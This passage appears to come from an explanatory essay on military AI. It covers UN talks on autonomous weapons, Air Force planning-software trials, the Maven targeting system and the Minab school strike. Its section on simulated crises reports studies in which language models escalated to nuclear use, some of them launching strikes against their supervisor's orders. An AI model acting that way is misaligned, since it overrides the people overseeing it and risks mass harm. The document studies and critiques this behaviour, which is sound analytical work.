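The draft suggested limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, much like the orders to the valley drones. It also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including by learning during the mission, without human intervention. It added that people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should disable itself.

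The phrase left open whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selected its target. The chair had asked this in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If people can, an order written at midnight may count as control over an attack at two in the morning. In its January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control. It also objected that the group had deleted a requirement for weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

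The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting. By then the text no longer included "context-appropriate". In another United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control. Turkey said that the new phrase did not require constant direct control, and that a weapon could perform autonomous functions, including navigating and protecting itself, within limits that a person had already authorised.

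In the same United Nations session as Turkey's statement, the chair explained that the report's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. A weapon can still fit the description if people set a category of target for it, such as "tanks". The chair distinguished this from choosing a specific group, such as one formation that the attackers have identified. The American directive draws a similar line. On that reading, the valley drones are autonomous weapons, but a drone that can only follow a truck its pilot has marked probably isn't.

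None of this text is binding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the text understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute, but also wanted negotiations to begin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, 50 states, not including Britain, called in October for a strict negotiating mandate.

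The convention's members met in Geneva in November and did not agree to negotiate binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate".

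The members instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Any one member can still block a binding text once the group finishes.

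## How have AI systems done at planning and command?

Several objections to autonomous command are claims about performance that can be tested. Since 2025, the US Air Force has run such tests in Las Vegas in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies and a team of Air Force programmers spend a week or two writing planning tools. *Battle managers*, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, then use the tools in a simulated war.

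### The DASH experiments

| Experiment | Task | People without the software | With the software | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out what can be done about a unit or event | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | About as many as people made |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | About as many as people made, but some were hard to spot |
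| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft whole courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48 per cent workable | Under a minute, 97 per cent workable for the best tool | Far fewer than people made, for the best tool |

In the first experiment, battle managers had to decide which actions were possible, permitted and desirable for each unit they faced, from attacking it to resupplying it. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the same order. Practice from the first scenario may explain part of the improvement, but probably not a sevenfold gain in speed.

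The speed figures for the second experiment depend on the measure used. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the number of options produced per unit of time and got a 400-fold difference. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said recommendations arrived sixteen times faster.

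Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The tools ranked their suggestions, so in practice the officer would look at the first few and rely on the ranking.

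Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. An officer needs more expertise to catch such mistakes than to spot an absurd plan. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. The Air Force estimated that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

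The third experiment produced the most impressive result. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to solve unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool scored 97 per cent and people scored 48 per cent.

Ohlund himself listed reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people tasks outside their normal training. One participant, an airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that its software could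 read them. In a war, somebody would have to do that again whenever the information changed.

The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the best human team might have scored well above 48 per cent. A staff usually drafts several plans and drops the bad ones. If a team writes three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being workable, at least one will be workable about 86 per cent of the time, though the team still has to recognise which one.

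The Air Force judged whether the plans were workable, which is easier than finding out whether they would beat an enemy who reacts. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. If software did all 13 steps, each with an independent 97 per cent chance of success, only about two plans in three would be free of errors. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

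The three rounds don't show a clear trend, because the task changed each time. In May 2026 the Air Force began linking the steps. Tools from different companies identified what was happening, matched forces to it and drafted courses of action, each passing its results to the next. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain who said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This is one officer's account, and the Air Force had not finished analysing the data.

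A later round introduced ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are a better test of command but harder to score. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no performance figures.

### Software that drafts a plan and takes corrections

Commanders usually want to change a finished plan when they receive it. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) imagine a planning system that immediately revises a plan when an officer asks for an approach from the opposite direction or marks part of the plan as bad.

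Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory built an early system of this kind, COA-GPT, in 2024. An officer gives a language model the mission, the available forces and a map. The model drafts a course of action within seconds, the officer comments in ordinary language, and the model revises the draft.

The researchers tested COA-GPT in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II adapted to resemble a military operation. Its plans achieved the mission better than those of older AI agents that had learned by trial and error, but they also led to more friendly casualties. Whether such a plan is better depends on how many soldiers the commander is willing to lose for the objective. The researchers compared COA-GPT only with other software, so the test provides little evidence about whether an army should prefer it to its own planners.

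### Language models in simulated crises

Political leaders and senior commanders must also decide whether to fight and how far to escalate. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models make such decisions. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

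Those models are now obsolete, but some of their successors behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models that reasoned longer were no safer.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought the alarm was premature. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model that had little safety training, and tested simple ways to make it escalate less. Lowering its *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Telling it to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

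The result on nuclear attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because the unmodified model launched only about six nuclear attacks in ten simulations. The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Still, a user could reduce escalation substantially by adding fewer than 50 words of instruction, so a model's behaviour in one simulation is not a fixed trait.

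In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and informed only the affected player that it was an accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war.

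Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on how GPT-5.2 played. It was cautious in open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use every time. But the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

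The 95 per cent figure may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic nuclear attack above using a tactical nuclear weapon, so a model that only made the threat would still count as having crossed the threshold for use.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions instead in a newer test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

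In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats to use them were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. This share averaged 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The difference may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. For example, a quarter of the answers that reviewers read for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

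These results look much milder than Payne's, partly because they count individual answers while Payne's count whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use on 2 per cent of turns would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 per cent of such games, and a model that chose nuclear threats or use on 8 per cent of turns would do so at least once in about 74 per cent. These calculations treat each turn as independent, but in a real crisis one side's threat changes what the other side does next.

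The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know that the next answer could be the opposite. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, and a lower setting might have made them more consistent. But a more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

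### What a simulated crisis can show

Simulations are good at exposing a model's unreliability before anyone relies on its advice. For example, they can show that the advice changes when someone reorders the options or adds a deadline. An army can also use simulations to compare two versions of a model, or to check whether a new instruction makes a model's advice less aggressive.

The simulations are much weaker evidence of how often a model would escalate in a real headquarters. Jensen and colleagues had the models choose from fixed answers, which left out options such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Payne gave the models long descriptions of risk-taking leaders to play, and in some scenarios told them that the opportunity might not come again. A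 model that plays such a leader aggressively may be following its instructions well.

Neither study has a human comparison group. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many decisions, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Nobody has published a comparison of that size for the models of late 2026, though one would be more informative than another contest between models.

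### Do people and machines together beat either alone?

Most armies plan to have software advise people, in the hope that the combination will do better than either alone. McDowell and colleagues expect this of future headquarters but don't test it. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence supported the idea by citing a 2005 chess tournament in which players could use any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer.

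Chess has since become a poor example for that argument. At the time of the 2005 tournament, people could still see things that the programs missed, but by 2017 a program playing without human help could win a tournament of this kind. Today a free program on a phone can beat the world champion, and a person who overrules it usually picks a worse move. Correspondence players may still consult programs, but nearly all their top-level games end in draws.

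That period may last much longer in war than in chess. A chess program has the rules and the position of every piece, whereas a planning tool may have no data on a bridge that collapsed this morning. An officer who knows about the collapse can improve the plan, however good the tool is at planning.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text.

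Human review can reduce the number of workable plans, as an example using the DASH figures and a hypothetical reviewer shows. Suppose an officer checks 100 plans from a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time. The officer wrongly rejects one good plan in ten, catches half of the bad ones, and replaces every rejected plan with a human plan that has a 48 per cent chance of working. The final set would contain about 93 workable plans, compared with 97 without the check.

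With a tool that is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same officer would raise the number of workable plans from 70 to about 74. Whether human review helps or hurts therefore depends on how good the tool is and how well the reviewer can tell good plans from bad, both of which an army could measure.

The experiments in the meta-analysis were mostly civilian, and they date from 2020 to 2023, before the current models. They are still a reason to test three groups: people alone, software alone and the two together. The published DASH figures don't compare all three. In the first round, the Air Force compared people alone to people using software, while its main figures for the third round compare people to software. A lieutenant in the third round described some of the software's plans as "80% solutions" that gave the staff something to build on. That suggests the combination is useful,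 but it doesn't show whether the combination beats the best tool alone.

Apart from any improvement in scores, a commander may have to approve a plan because somebody must answer for it, even if the review occasionally makes the plan worse.

### Maven in the Iran war

Maven is the best-known AI system in American targeting. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyze drone video with software. The current version, built mainly by Palantir, puts imagery, intelligence reports and lists of possible targets on one screen and helps staff move a target from detection to attack.

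Before the Iran war, there was already evidence that Maven saved labour. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a war, so it is at best a rough guide.

In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Software has improved since then, but a system can make a staff much faster and still be worse than people at one of its basic tasks.

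The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace alone doesn't prove that the review was careless, because many people can check targets at the same time and staff can prepare fixed targets long before a war. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift each. Whether the review was careful depends on how many reviewers there were, how long they had and what they could see.

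Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits an AI tool with saving many aircraft in the war, according to *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). Epic Fury is the American name for the operation. The claim may well be true, but it is his judgement and not a comparison with similar missions flown without the tool.

### What went wrong at Minab?

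The strike on the school in Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. The building had not been part of a military compound for at least a decade.

The causes are less certain. Newsweek describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

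Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, if any, and said that a human makes the final decision. All of these accounts come from parties with a stake in the matter. Officials may prefer to blame a machine, and companies have good reason to defend their products.

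Bad data is the best-supported explanation. If a record still described the school as part of the compound, it had been wrong for years before the war. But people decide how often to update such records and whether to check a recent image before an attack. If officers also ignored warnings, as the press reported, they were partly responsible for the failure.

Something very similar happened without modern AI in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war and killed three people. The CIA had used a faulty method to locate a Yugoslav military agency, and the databases meant to catch such mistakes still showed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target didn't stop the attack.

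Software could still have made the error at Minab more likely to end in a strike. A system that presents an old record beside fresh ones, in the same format and with the same apparent confidence, gives a busy officer little reason to check it, and haste would leave less time to do so. It is unknown whether either happened. Finding out would require Maven's logs of where the target came from, how old the imagery was, what the system recommended, and how long the person who approved the strike spent on it.

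Software might also have prevented the strike. A program could have compared old and new satellite pictures of buildings, a task with plentiful data and a clear question, and flagged every target whose surroundings had changed since its last review. A commander would then have had to delay strikes on those targets until an analyst had looked at them.
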